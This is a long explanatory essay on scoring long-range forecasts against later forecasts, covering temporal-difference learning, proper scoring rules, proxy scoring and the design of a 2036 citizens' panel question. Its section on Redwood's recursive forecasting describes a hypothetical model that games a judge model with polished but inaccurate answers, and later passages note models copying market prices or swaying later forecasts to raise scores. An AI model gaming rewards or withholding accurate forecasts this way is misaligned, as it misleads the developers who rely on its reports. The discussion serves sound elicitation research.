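# Scoring long-range forecasts against later forecasts: chains that end in a distant panel's verdict

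## What a chained forecast is and why long delays call for one

A chained forecast is a series of dated forecasts about one distant event. A scorer marks each forecast against the next one in the series and the last against the event, so the first score arrives long before the event. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a numerical reward. Writers on prediction markets have arrived at much the same scheme, and AI safety researchers have now proposed it for language models.

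Chained forecasts are attractive when the outcome is years away. Suppose a citizens' panel will vote in December 2036 on whether a certain practice is wrong, and a developer in 2026 wants a language model that can forecast the vote. The model can give a probability today, but training works by rewarding good answers more than bad ones, and nobody will know which answers were good until the panel votes.

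In the chained version, the model forecasts the vote every December from 2026 to 2035. In December 2027 the developer scores the 2026 forecast by comparing it with the new one. The developer repeats this each December through 2035, then scores the 2035 forecast against the vote itself. Each forecast forms a link with the later forecast or verdict used to score it, so the chain has ten links. The later forecast or verdict is the link's target. The vote is the final judgment, and scoring the last forecast against it is the anchor, the only point where the chain scores a forecast against something other than the model's own later forecast.

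### Scoring a probability

A single vote cannot confirm or refute a forecast of 70%, because either result is consistent with it. Forecasts on many questions can be checked for calibration, which means that events happen about as often as predicted, so those rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, measured calibration for the language model GPT-OSS-120B. They sorted its forecasts into ten bins and compared the average forecast in each bin with the share of questions that resolved to yes. The average gap was 0.110 before training and 0.043 after the training run that did best on this measure. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one question from another. In their test set 28.5% of the questions resolved to yes, so a model that answered 28.5% every time would have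 been almost perfectly calibrated.

A scoring rule grades each forecast separately once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. A 70% forecast that the panel will vote "wrong" scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. The 70% forecast gets −0.36 in the first case and −1.20 in the second.

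Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If a forecaster believes 70% and reports 70%, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90% instead, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Under a rule that used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

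Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, state the general condition. Write S(p, Y) for the score of a report p when the outcome is Y, with higher scores better, and let q be the true distribution of outcomes. The rule S is strictly proper if

E<sub>Y∼q</sub>[S(q, Y)] ≥ E<sub>Y∼q</sub>[S(p, Y)] for every q and p, with equality only when p = q.

The guarantee is about Y, an outcome. Nine of the ten links in the panel chain replace Y with another forecast, and it takes some work to determine whether the guarantee still holds.

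### What goes missing during a ten-year wait

Developers today train forecasting models mostly on questions that resolve soon. In Turtel and colleagues' data, the horizons run from 7 to 90 days. *Future-as-Label* (2026) takes a similar approach. The model forecasts each event four times, and the trainer computes a log score for each forecast after the event has resolved.

The system of Ye and colleagues looks more like a chain because its model forecasts each question on several dates before it resolves, each time searching the news available by that date and reporting fresh probabilities. But the trainer scores every forecast against the eventual outcome, which makes this outcome-only training. The training set had 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and 3,965 event-date pairs. The method works on short questions, and the model's Brier score on held-out events from spring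 2026 fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores run higher than on yes-or-no questions because many of the questions have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared differences over all of them.) With the panel, the same method would leave all ten forecasts without a score until December 2036.

In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Tereick lists the problems that arise when nobody can wait for the answer. The organiser can't pay forecasters for accuracy, identify the good ones, or give them feedback to learn from. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against setting the evaluation date so far ahead that human forecasters no longer care about it, and names climate change and earthquakes as topics where this is likely to be a problem.

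Even once the outcome is known, it gives little information about what went wrong along the way. Working out which earlier outputs deserve credit or blame for a later result is called credit assignment. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, raise this problem even for questions that resolve quickly. Their agent, Milkyway, returns to a question while it is still open, compares the new evidence and forecast with its earlier notes, and records guidance for the next visit. Like a chain, this method uses a later look at an open question to learn about an earlier one, but it isn't a chain because the later forecast doesn't score the earlier forecast.

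Tereick's remedy is the short-term proxy, an earlier question whose answer bears on the later one. His example is whether an AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as a proxy for whether AI will have superhuman abilities much later. For the panel, one might ask whether a 2028 poll will find a majority against the practice. Forecasts of the poll are easy to score, but someone still has to estimate how likely the panel is to vote "wrong" given each poll result, and nobody can check that estimate before 2036. Tereick acknowledges this difficulty and turns to schemes that reward forecasters by comparing their answers with one another's. A chain keeps the original question and scores each forecast against a later forecast of it, until the panel's verdict scores the last one.

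### The temporal-difference update

This way of scoring is much older than language models. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) illustrates it with a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he says 50% and on Tuesday 75%. Conventional learning methods wait until Saturday and then adjust all the week's predictions toward what happened. Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts Monday's prediction toward Tuesday's, so it raises the prediction for days that resemble Monday whether or not it rains on Saturday. Sutton traces the earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of the next.

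The simplest version of the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

On the panel's first link the symbols read as follows.

- s is the situation in December 2026, meaning everything the model can find out about the vote by then, and s′ is the situation in December 2027.
- V(s) is the model's forecast in the first situation, say 0.60, and V(s′) its forecast in the second, say 0.70.
- r is any reward from the world between the two dates. The panel decides nothing in 2027, so r = 0.
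- γ is the discount rate, which shrinks rewards that lie further off. A vote in 2036 should count in full, so γ = 1.
- α is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap to close in one step, say 0.1.

The target is r + γV(s′), here 0.70. The whole bracket is the prediction error, here 0.10, and the update moves the forecast from 0.60 to 0.61. The last link has no later forecast, so the panel's vote takes its place. If the model forecast 0.80 in December 2035 and the panel then votes "wrong", the target is 1 and the forecast moves to 0.82. These updates change the forecasts the model would give in similar circumstances from then on, but leave the one it gave in 2026 as it was.

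Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Its practical appeal is that a learner can update sooner. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the full return can be computed only after the whole episode, whereas the temporal-difference (TD) target is ready after one step.

A later forecast can be a better target than the actual outcome, as Sutton shows with a board game. Suppose long experience shows that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a position nobody has seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and wins anyway. A learner that uses only outcomes has one data point for the new position, a win, and rates it highly. A TD learner rates it as poor because it led to a position that usually loses. That is the sounder conclusion, since the new position had nothing to do with the later luck. Sutton notes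 that the TD learner would be wrong if the bad position always led to a win when reached from the new one, and the outcome would then be the better target.

A robotics paper, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), makes the same trade. It trains a model to estimate how likely a robot is to complete its task, using the estimate at the next step as the target. In the ideal case, this target has the same expected value as the final outcome but is less noisy. On the paper's benchmark, the model trained this way also tracked task progress better than one trained on final outcomes. But robots finish many episodes, and each success or failure helps correct the estimates, whereas the panel votes only once.

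### Forecasts about forecasts

Prediction markets have their own version of the waiting problem, and it is about money. Mann (2023), in *Iterative Prediction Markets*, imagines a market on whether anyone will discover faster-than-light travel before 2030. "No" is a safe bet, but at a price of 90 cents on the dollar with six and a half years to go it returns about 1.5% a year, so few people will bother to correct the price. He proposes a ladder of yearly markets. The 2024 market would pay out according to whether the 2025 market leaned towards yes or no thirty days after opening, the 2025 market according to the lean of the 2026 one, and the last would resolve on the facts in 2030. (A payout on the lean alone discards most of the information in the price, a flaw that matters once one asks how to score a link.)

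By 2024 such questions also had a general name, higher-order forecasts. A first-order forecast is about the world, a second-order forecast is about a first-order forecast, and so on. One suggestion from that year already has the same structure as the panel example and uses the word "chained". For an event in 2050, forecasters predict what the next year's forecast will be, and repeat this each year until the outcome is known in 2050.

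There is a fair objection to chaining forecasts with markets. In a liquid market, a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then, so an ordinary long-dated market already pays people for predicting later prices. In an illiquid market, it isn't clear that next year's price will be any good, and then predicting it is a poor use of time. I think the first point has much less force for a model in training, which has no position to sell and gets intermediate scores only if the developer sets them up. The second point applies just as much to a model, since the later forecasts it is trained to predict may not be any good either.

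### Redwood's recursive forecasting

The fullest proposal for language models is *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It starts with an imaginary model called Requiem in the summer of 2032. Requiem's forecasts one or two weeks out are excellent, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. On 7 August, its users ask who will win the presidential election on 7 November. Requiem gives a long, polished answer that proves poor over the following weeks, even on intermediate points that the model's short-range record suggests it should have got right.

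The problem comes from how Requiem was trained. Its developers always gave the reward soon after the answer, so they scored only forecasts that resolved within about a month against what actually happened. For longer forecasts, a second model immediately judged how good the answer looked. If Requiem is what the post calls a myopic fitness-seeker, roughly a model that mainly pursues near-term reward, then on a three-month question it has an incentive to impress the second model but no particular incentive to be accurate. Requiem may well have the knowledge to forecast accurately, but the developers have failed to elicit it.

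The remedy is to cut the three months into steps short enough for the model to care about.

| Date | What the developer asks | What scores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your 7 October forecast of the election? | The answer of 7 September |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | The answer of 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win the election? | The result on 7 November |

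Each comparison yields a reward about a month after the answer, and the developer trains the model on that reward. The developer also explains the arrangement to the model, including why an unbiased forecast should be its best strategy. The model has to believe that the later comparisons will happen. If it thinks the exercise is a test with no reward, it will go back to producing whatever looks good now. The method also doesn't help with a model that is short-sighted about something other than reward, such as pleasing the person who asked.

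Arun sets out the TD rule alongside this procedure, with r = 0 and γ = 1 as in the panel example, but distinguishes their purposes. TD learning improves a predictor, while recursive forecasting is primarily a way to get a good predictor to report what it can already work out, which is called elicitation. The prospect of next month's comparison is supposed to prompt that report, so the method might succeed before any training. If the model isn't yet a competent forecaster, the updates have to teach it, and the procedure becomes much more like ordinary TD learning.

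The questions are also worded differently. Requiem has to predict its own later predictions, while the model in the panel example forecasts the vote itself every December, and its later forecast serves only as the target. The spacing of the links matters more than the wording. Yearly links would not work for a model like Requiem, because every reward would fall well beyond its horizon of about a month. Reaching December 2036 in monthly steps would take 120 links instead of ten.

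### Three questions about the substitution

Arun argues that honest forecasters should still score best when they are scored against a later forecast, because the later forecaster has its own reasons to avoid any mistake that an earlier one could foresee. This argument works backward from the anchor, and it requires every forecaster in the chain to expect the next one to follow the same reasoning.

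Errors may grow along the chain. A model that predicts its successor will lean towards optimism has some incentive to lean the same way, and a longer chain has more links where this can happen. But each link is also a chance to catch the error, and training only on outcomes would offer no such chance before 2036.

Sutton's board game suggests that a model can learn faster by scoring forecasts against later ones, provided the later estimates are already fairly good. But the simplest TD rule passes information back only one forecast per pass through the record. If all ten forecasts started at 50%, the first pass after the vote would change only the December 2035 forecast, and it would take nine more passes to reach December 2026. Sutton notes that working through the record from end to beginning avoids this, but for the panel that means waiting for the vote.

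## Choosing the final judgment and the steps towards it

In 2026, a developer has to define the panel's eventual vote, because every forecast in the chain is a forecast of that vote. A clear definition is hard to write. Polymarket, Kalshi and Metaculus put a lot of human effort into writing questions, and they still often have to annul one or settle a dispute about how it resolved. Annulling a three-month question wastes three months of forecasts, but an ambiguity in the definition of the panel's vote might surface only after ten years of scores had gone into training.

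### What the panel decides

The description "a citizens' panel will vote on whether a practice is wrong" leaves open most of what will determine the result. A usable definition might specify that the organisers draw 101 adults by lot from the electoral roll. The members would hear witnesses from both sides over six weekends, without seeing the model's forecasts, which might influence them. They would then vote by secret ballot on whether the practice is morally wrong in most cases where people now engage in it. The verdict would be the answer given by more than half of the members.

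Changing any of these details changes what the model is forecasting. A panel of moral philosophers might well vote differently from 101 people drawn from the electoral roll. Plenty of people think adultery is wrong but don't want it to be a crime, so "wrong" and "should be illegal" are different questions. The date matters too, because some of the adults in the 2036 draw are eight years old today, and a forecast has to allow for changes in the roll as well as changes of mind.

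An odd number of members rules out a tie as long as nobody abstains, but a majority rule treats a vote of 51 to 50 the same as a unanimous one. The developer could instead ask for the share of members who will vote "wrong", which gives the last link a more informative target than a yes or no.

The panel may never meet, because a government cancels it or the money runs out. The usual remedy is to annul the question if that happens, so each forecast is the probability of a "wrong" vote given that the panel votes. In a chain, this can reward an incorrect forecast. Suppose an election in 2027 is a toss-up between two parties. If party A wins, the panel will certainly meet and has an 80% chance of voting "wrong". If party B wins, the panel has a 50% chance of meeting and, if it meets, a 50% chance of voting "wrong". In December 2026, the probability of a meeting is 75% and the probability of a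 meeting with a "wrong" vote is 52.5%, so the correct conditional forecast is 52.5/75, or 70%. But the correct conditional forecast in December 2027 will be either 80% or 50%, which averages 65%. A model's expected score on this link is therefore better if it forecasts 65% than if it forecasts the correct 70%. The developer could fix this by cancelling the scores of chains whose panels never met, but would learn which ones to cancel only after training on them.

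A safer forecast covers three outcomes: "wrong", "not wrong" and "no verdict by the end of 2036". The 2026 forecast of "wrong" is then 52.5%, which equals the average of the two possible 2027 forecasts, 80% and 25%. Anyone can still calculate the conditional probability by division.

### Whether the verdict is right

A forecast of 70% estimates how the panel will vote. A chain could forecast that vote perfectly without showing whether the practice is wrong.

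People's considered judgments can differ from the truth even where the truth is easy to check. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, asked volunteers for the probability that a statement was true. Some statements were rough numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and others were claims by American politicians that professional fact-checkers had rated. Each volunteer gave a quick answer and could revise it given more time. The researchers then tried to predict the final, slow answers. One method was given the truth and predicted that everybody would be certain of the right answer. On the numerical questions its mean squared error was 0.216, worse than the 0.138 for predicting 50% every time. Knowing the truth helped only when the method also used people's usual level of confidence,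 which lowered the error to 0.111.

The panel's verdict is arguably still evidence about the practice, because members have time to correct mistakes of fact and notice where their own views conflict, and their individual errors partly cancel. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 101 members independently had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But if each had a 45% chance, the majority would be wrong about 84% of the time, and people who share a culture and hear the same witnesses aren't independent. Large majorities have approved of slavery and other practices that almost everyone now condemns. Extra thought may also help less than hoped, since the slow judgments that Evans and colleagues collected were more accurate on average than the quick ones, but by a smaller margin than they had expected. And someone who thinks there are no moral facts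 can't treat the verdict as evidence of one. A developer who wants to act on the forecast as moral guidance therefore has to defend the panel separately.

### Who supplies the targets

Between 2027 and 2035 the target has to come from somewhere other than the panel. There are four plausible suppliers.

| Supplier | Independence from the model | Information | Cost | Ease of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
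| The model's own later forecast | None | Another year of news | A few runs | Very easy, since one system gives both numbers |
| A successor model | Low, if it shares training data and a developer | Another year of news, and perhaps more skill | A few runs | Easy if the successor reads or trains on the earlier forecasts |
| A crowd or market | Fairly high, unless people consult the model | Whatever the participants know | Prizes or subsidies for years | Easy in a thin market, hard in a busy one |
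| A small panel that deliberates early | High | What people conclude after hearing the arguments | Recruitment, witnesses and members' time | A few members can sway the result |

The model's own later forecast is easy to get but unsteady. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, measured how much separate runs of a search agent disagree about the same question on the same date. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions where the agent could see a market price, the average standard deviation was 0.094. It fell to 0.030 when the agent kept a running summary of its evidence and its current probability, though the same change made GPT-5.4 slightly less steady. In one example, five runs that all started at 50% ended far apart because they searched for different things. A rise from 0.60 in December 2026 to 0.70 in December 2027 could therefore result from which searches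 the agent happened to run. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, and in Murphy's tests it also made the forecasts more accurate. Murphy adds that a language model's updates may not meet the consistency conditions of Bayesian inference, the standard theory of how to revise probabilities. Even an averaged forecast may therefore move for reasons other than evidence.

Over ten years the developer will replace the model several times, so the later forecast will usually come from a successor. Newer models have tended to forecast better. On ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that nobody can yet answer, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report adjusted Brier scores of 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released about two years later (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed in *AI models have likely reached parity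 with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Neither side can say much about ten-year forecasts, because the earliest of those that ForecastBench has included since 2024 won't come due until 2034.

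### The crowd as a stand-in

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is also the closest working precedent for the crowd option. It releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, some of them from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. At the time of the paper, its question bank held 2,060 questions from these platforms, many of which stay open for months or years. Every night, forecasts on the open questions get a provisional score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. If a model forecast 0.60 and the crowd has since moved to 0.70, the provisional score is 0.01. When the question resolves, the final score uses the actual outcome instead of the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues justify scoring against the crowd by saying that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution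 date approaches.

The current leaderboard seems to have dropped the provisional scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) worked through the scoring code and recomputed the human experts' score on market questions using only the 57 of the original 90 that had resolved. The result was 75.58, and the published score is 75.6. This match isn't official confirmation of the rules, but it strongly suggests that the other 33 questions don't count.

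The same analysis supports the reasoning behind the original method. Over 3,175 resolved questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 on the day the organisers compiled the questions and 0.0767 ten days later, an improvement of 9%. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. But Karger and colleagues select questions with plenty of trading, and about half of the prices in the pool were within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A market on a panel vote in 2036 would probably have little trading and an unsettled price for most of the time it was open, so its price would be a much weaker target.

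A model scored against a crowd's later forecast may also simply copy the current one. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. If the developer shows the model this December's price and scores it against next December's, copying will score well and teach the model almost nothing about the panel. Hiding the price helps only if the model can't look it up. The developer should at least calculate what copying would have scored. On ForecastBench's index, where a constant 50% forecast gets 50 points, Dominus reports a score of 70.9 for copying. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically got 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

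### Early panels and quick judgments

A small early panel costs the most, but it is the only supplier that shows directly what people conclude after hearing the arguments. Suppose twelve citizens deliberate for a weekend in 2029 and eight vote "wrong". The developer can't use 8/12, or 0.67, as the target, because that is the share of votes in 2029 and the target must be the probability that a majority votes "wrong" in 2036. Someone has to convert the share into that probability, perhaps by asking the twelve citizens to forecast the later vote. Early panels can also be used to audit the chain.

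The 2018 experiment by Evans and colleagues tested how far quick early judgments can replace slow ones. On the numerical questions, volunteers had 15 seconds for a quick answer, another 60 for a second answer and another 180 for the slow one. For the political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and volunteers could search the web. The researchers collected 18,577 judgments on the numerical questions and 7,974 on the political claims. They then hid most of the slow answers from the prediction algorithms, leaving them available for only 3% of cases in the most severe test.

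| Mean squared error in predicting slow answers | Numerical questions | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression, all slow answers available for training | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Pooled regression, slow answers for 3% of cases | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

On the numerical questions, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage over a constant 50% forecast when nearly all the slow answers were removed. Evans and colleagues still judged their dataset a poor testing ground, because the quick and slow answers were too similar and differences between volunteers were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the algorithms also couldn't learn much from the wording. The regression ignored the wording and pooled other people's answers to the same question, so it would have had no basis for predicting answers to a question that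 nobody had answered yet.

A current language model would be far better at reading the questions, but the experiment still wouldn't closely match the panel, because it compared one person's answers a few minutes apart and the panel chain would compare different people's answers years apart. *Predicting Slow Judgments* presents the project as possible groundwork for training fast systems to predict human judgments made with increasing amounts of help. Ought, which ran the project with researchers at Oxford, has discontinued the app that collected the data. The most useful advice for a panel designer is to choose a task on which more thought steadily improves the answer, and to collect richer answers than a probability on a true-or-false question. For an early panel, that means recording the vote share and the members' reasons as well as the majority.

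The average of several runs of a successor model is the realistic choice for most links in the panel chain. Two or three early panels would add some human judgment before 2036, and would probably be more useful than a market in which hardly anyone trades.

### Asking about the vote or about the next forecast

A nested question like the one in Arun's election example becomes unwieldy over ten years. The 2026 panel would have to answer "What will you say in 2027 that you will say in 2028...", and so on through 2035 to the vote.

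Under the right conditions, the nested question has the same answer as the plain question about the vote. Let V be 1 if the panel votes "wrong" and 0 otherwise, let I<sub>t</sub> be everything the forecaster knows in year t, and let F<sub>t</sub> = E[V | I<sub>t</sub>] be the correct forecast that year. If the forecaster in year t + 1 still knows everything in I<sub>t</sub>, then

E[F<sub>t+1</sub> | I<sub>t</sub>] = F<sub>t</sub>.

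This is the law of iterated expectations. Suppose in December 2034 there is an 80% chance that next year's forecast will be 0.70 and a 20% chance that it will be 0.20. The average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, and if those later forecasts will be correct, 0.60 is also the December 2034 probability of a "wrong" vote. The same step can be repeated for any number of nested forecasts. The nested question has to ask for the average forecast, because the most likely one is 0.70 rather than 0.60.

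The best forecast of the panel's vote differs from the best prediction of next year's forecast when the later forecaster lacks information the earlier one had. Suppose an unpublished survey raises the 2026 model's forecast from 0.60 to 0.75, and its successor will never see the survey. The 2026 model should then give 0.75 for the vote, though it may be right to predict that next year's forecast will still be 0.60. A dated archive of evidence, open to every later forecaster, removes most of this problem.

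The two answers also differ when the later forecaster is biased. If next year's forecasts will run ten points too high, they will be 0.80 or 0.30 and average 0.70, while the probability of the vote stays at 0.60. Repeating the plain question doesn't keep this bias out of the answer, because the developer scores the answer against next year's forecast under either wording, and 0.70 gets the better expected score. The nested wording at least describes what the developer is scoring. The plain wording is easier to follow and produces forecasts that people can use. A developer could ask both questions before training begins and compare the answers. A difference would mean that the model already predicts its successor will be wrong or less well informed.

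### How many links, and when

Shorter links bring the first reward sooner, but less real news arrives during each one. For a forecaster that starts at 0.60 and always updates correctly, the expected squared changes along the whole chain add up to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, however many links there are. If the news arrives evenly, each of ten yearly links gets 0.024, which is a typical change of about 15 percentage points. With 120 monthly links, the typical change is about 4.5 points, less than half of the 9.4-point spread that Murphy measured between single runs without a running summary. Averaging about 18 runs would reduce the noise in the target to half the typical monthly change. A model that optimizes only for the next month's reward may need monthly links anyway, along with the extra runs.

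News doesn't arrive evenly, however, so some dates are better than others. Tereick's work on short-term proxies offers a way to choose them, using two measures from medical and statistical testing. Sensitivity is the probability that the early event happens if the distant one will, and specificity is the probability that it doesn't happen if the distant one won't. A perfect proxy has both at 100%, but it is easy to reach 100% on one by giving up the other.

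A 2028 poll might find a majority against the practice. If the starting forecast that the panel will vote "wrong" is 0.60, and such a majority has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% as a sign of that verdict, finding one would raise the forecast to 0.80 and not finding one would lower it to 0.30. The expected log score for forecasting the panel's vote would improve from −0.67 to −0.54. A unanimous vote in parliament to ban the practice by 2028 would have perfect specificity if it never happens unless the panel will later vote "wrong". But if its sensitivity is only 5%, it will almost certainly not happen, and the expected score would improve by about an eighth as much. It is therefore worth having a link that closes just after the poll, but a link timed to the parliamentary vote will usually record nothing.

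Tereick calls this gain in expected score the value of information. He also considers how much an event would reduce disagreement among forecasters, and reports that the two measures don't always coincide, though he had first guessed they would. Reducing disagreement may matter more to a developer who needs people to agree on what to do. He suggests that domain experts propose the events, because they can think of possibilities others would miss, and that good forecasters supply the probabilities. For the panel, people who study public opinion might propose the poll and the selection of witnesses, and forecasters would estimate how much each would move the vote.

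Fixed yearly dates are simple and leave no room for discretion, but some links will close after a year in which little happened. Dates tied to events avoid this, but the developer should write the rule in advance, such as one week after the 2028 poll is published, or 31 December 2028 if there is no poll. If the developer chose the date after seeing the forecasts, a lucky run could pass for a well-timed link. Some chains could also end at a random date, mainly for the effect on incentives. A reasonable schedule for the panel keeps the ten December forecasts and adds a link after each of the few events that experts expect to matter most.

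## Scoring a single link

The developer needs a formula that turns two forecasts into a score. Let p be the model's forecast in December 2026, Q the forecast in December 2027, and Y the panel's vote, which is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong". The developer wants p to be the model's honest probability that Y will be 1, but in 2027 they can compare p only with Q.

### Squared error and the log score

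To use the Brier score on a link, the developer puts Q in the place of the outcome, so the penalty is (p − Q)². Its expected value has two parts:

E[(p − Q)²] = (p − E[Q])² + Var(Q).

The variance, Var(Q), measures how far next year's forecast is likely to fall from its average, and it doesn't depend on p. The model can reduce only the other part, which is zero when p = E[Q].

The log score needs a small change because Q is a fraction. The developer treats it as a fractional label, so that a later forecast of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a yes and three tenths of a no. The score is Q ln p + (1 − Q) ln(1 − p), and its expected value is

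E[Q] ln p + (1 − E[Q]) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is E[Q]/p − (1 − E[Q])/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = E[Q]. So both scores are best when the model reports the average of next year's possible forecasts.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this version of the log score for questions that nobody can settle. They note that one could instead draw a yes or no at random, with Q as the chance of a yes, and apply the ordinary log score. The best report would be the same, but the draw would add needless noise. They also subtract the previous forecast's score from each payment. This leaves the best report unchanged, and a forecaster who copies the previous forecast earns exactly zero.

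If the later forecast Q is correct given what its maker knows, and its maker still knows everything the model knew in 2026, then E[Q] = E[Y] by the law of iterated expectations, where Y is the vote. The report that scores best in 2027 is then the honest probability of a "wrong" vote.

Many formulas other than squared error would also work. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) restates a theorem that Savage published in 1971. Under mild conditions, the mean is the best report if and only if the penalty for a report x and a target y has the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ is convex (it curves upwards). Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* proves that, under any such penalty, the best prediction of an unknown quantity (Q, on a link) is its average given the earlier observations.

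### What the later forecaster must be like

The derivation assumes that the later forecaster is honest, but an honest forecaster can still be consistently too optimistic. The algebra requires Q to have the right average. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove this for any proxy, meaning a number that stands in for an unknown outcome. If θ is the true probability of the event, the squared-error score against a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average is θ for every θ. An unbiased proxy may be wrong every time, as long as its errors cancel on average.

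Random noise in the later forecast therefore doesn't change which report is best for the model. The spread of 0.094 that Murphy measured between separate runs of a search agent would add about 0.009 to the expected penalty, whatever the model reported. But a consistent bias in the later forecast would shift the best report by the full amount of the bias.

Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for the United States intelligence community. Their proxy was the crowd's average forecast, pushed away from 50% so that 60% became 69%. Scores against this proxy were almost as good as scores against the real outcomes at predicting how accurate each of 426 forecasters would be on other questions. They concede that any proxy built this way will be slightly biased, though a forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it.

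That experiment was about identifying good forecasters, but a developer also needs to know whether proxy scoring makes people try harder or answer more honestly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews the thin evidence on this. In one experiment on unlikely events, Atanasov and colleagues found that proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did, compared with simply asking people for their beliefs. In another, Court and colleagues paid people more for predictions of film revenues that were close to the median prediction. Those predictions beat random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions when the researchers compared their estimates with the true outcomes. This is weak evidence against proxies, because the questions differed and it isn't clear how well participants understood the payment. Neither experiment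 scored people against a forecast made a year later.

The later forecaster must also have the information the earlier one had. In the example of the unpublished survey that raises the 2026 forecast from 0.60 to 0.75, the 2027 forecaster might see only a new poll. The poll will find a majority against the practice 80% of the time if the panel is going to vote "wrong" and 30% of the time if it isn't, and given the vote, its result is independent of the survey. Starting from 0.60, the later forecaster will move to 0.80 if the poll finds a majority and to 0.30 otherwise. The 2026 model assigns a 67.5% probability to a majority, so its expected value for Q is 0.64. Its best report on this link is therefore 0.64, even though it assigns a probability of 0.75 to a "wrong" vote.

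More news in 2027 would narrow the gap, because it would give the later forecaster other evidence of the truth. With five such polls, the average of Q would be 0.70. Srinivasan and colleagues prove more generally that their upper limit on the gap shrinks by a constant factor with each independent piece of evidence the later forecaster gains. Polls about one issue are seldom independent, so a shared archive of evidence is a more dependable remedy.

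The last condition is that p doesn't affect Q. If the later forecaster reads p and moves towards it, the model can improve its score by influencing Q, and the algebra above no longer identifies the best report.

### Correcting a yes-or-no stand-in

An early panel that votes yes or no is usually a biased proxy, but a developer who knows how often it errs can correct for this. Suppose an early panel votes "wrong" in 80% of the cases where the final panel will, and in 30% of the cases where the final panel won't. If a model puts the probability of a final "wrong" vote at 0.9, it should put the probability of an early "wrong" vote at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A model scored against the early vote therefore does best by reporting 0.75 rather than 0.9.

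*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives a formula that restores the incentive. Let S(p, Y) be the ordinary penalty, e<sub>1</sub> the chance that the early panel votes "not wrong" when the final panel will vote "wrong", and e<sub>0</sub> the chance of the opposite mistake. If the early panel votes "wrong", the corrected penalty is

[(1 − e<sub>0</sub>) S(p, 1) − e<sub>1</sub> S(p, 0)] / (1 − e<sub>0</sub> − e<sub>1</sub>).

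If the early vote is "not wrong", the developer swaps the two error rates and the two outcomes in the numerator. With the Brier score and a forecast of 0.9, the corrected penalty is −0.31 after an early "wrong" and 1.29 after an early "not wrong". The average penalty equals the ordinary Brier score in both cases: 0.8 × (−0.31) + 0.2 × 1.29 = 0.01 when the final vote will be "wrong", and 0.81 when it will be "not wrong".

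The correction makes individual scores much noisier. It also requires error rates that nobody can measure for this panel before 2036, so the developer would have to estimate them from other questions that panels have considered twice. The correction also assumes that the early panel's mistakes are unrelated to whatever moved the forecast, which is doubtful if the panel and the forecaster followed the same campaign in the press.

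### One forecast, four ways to score it

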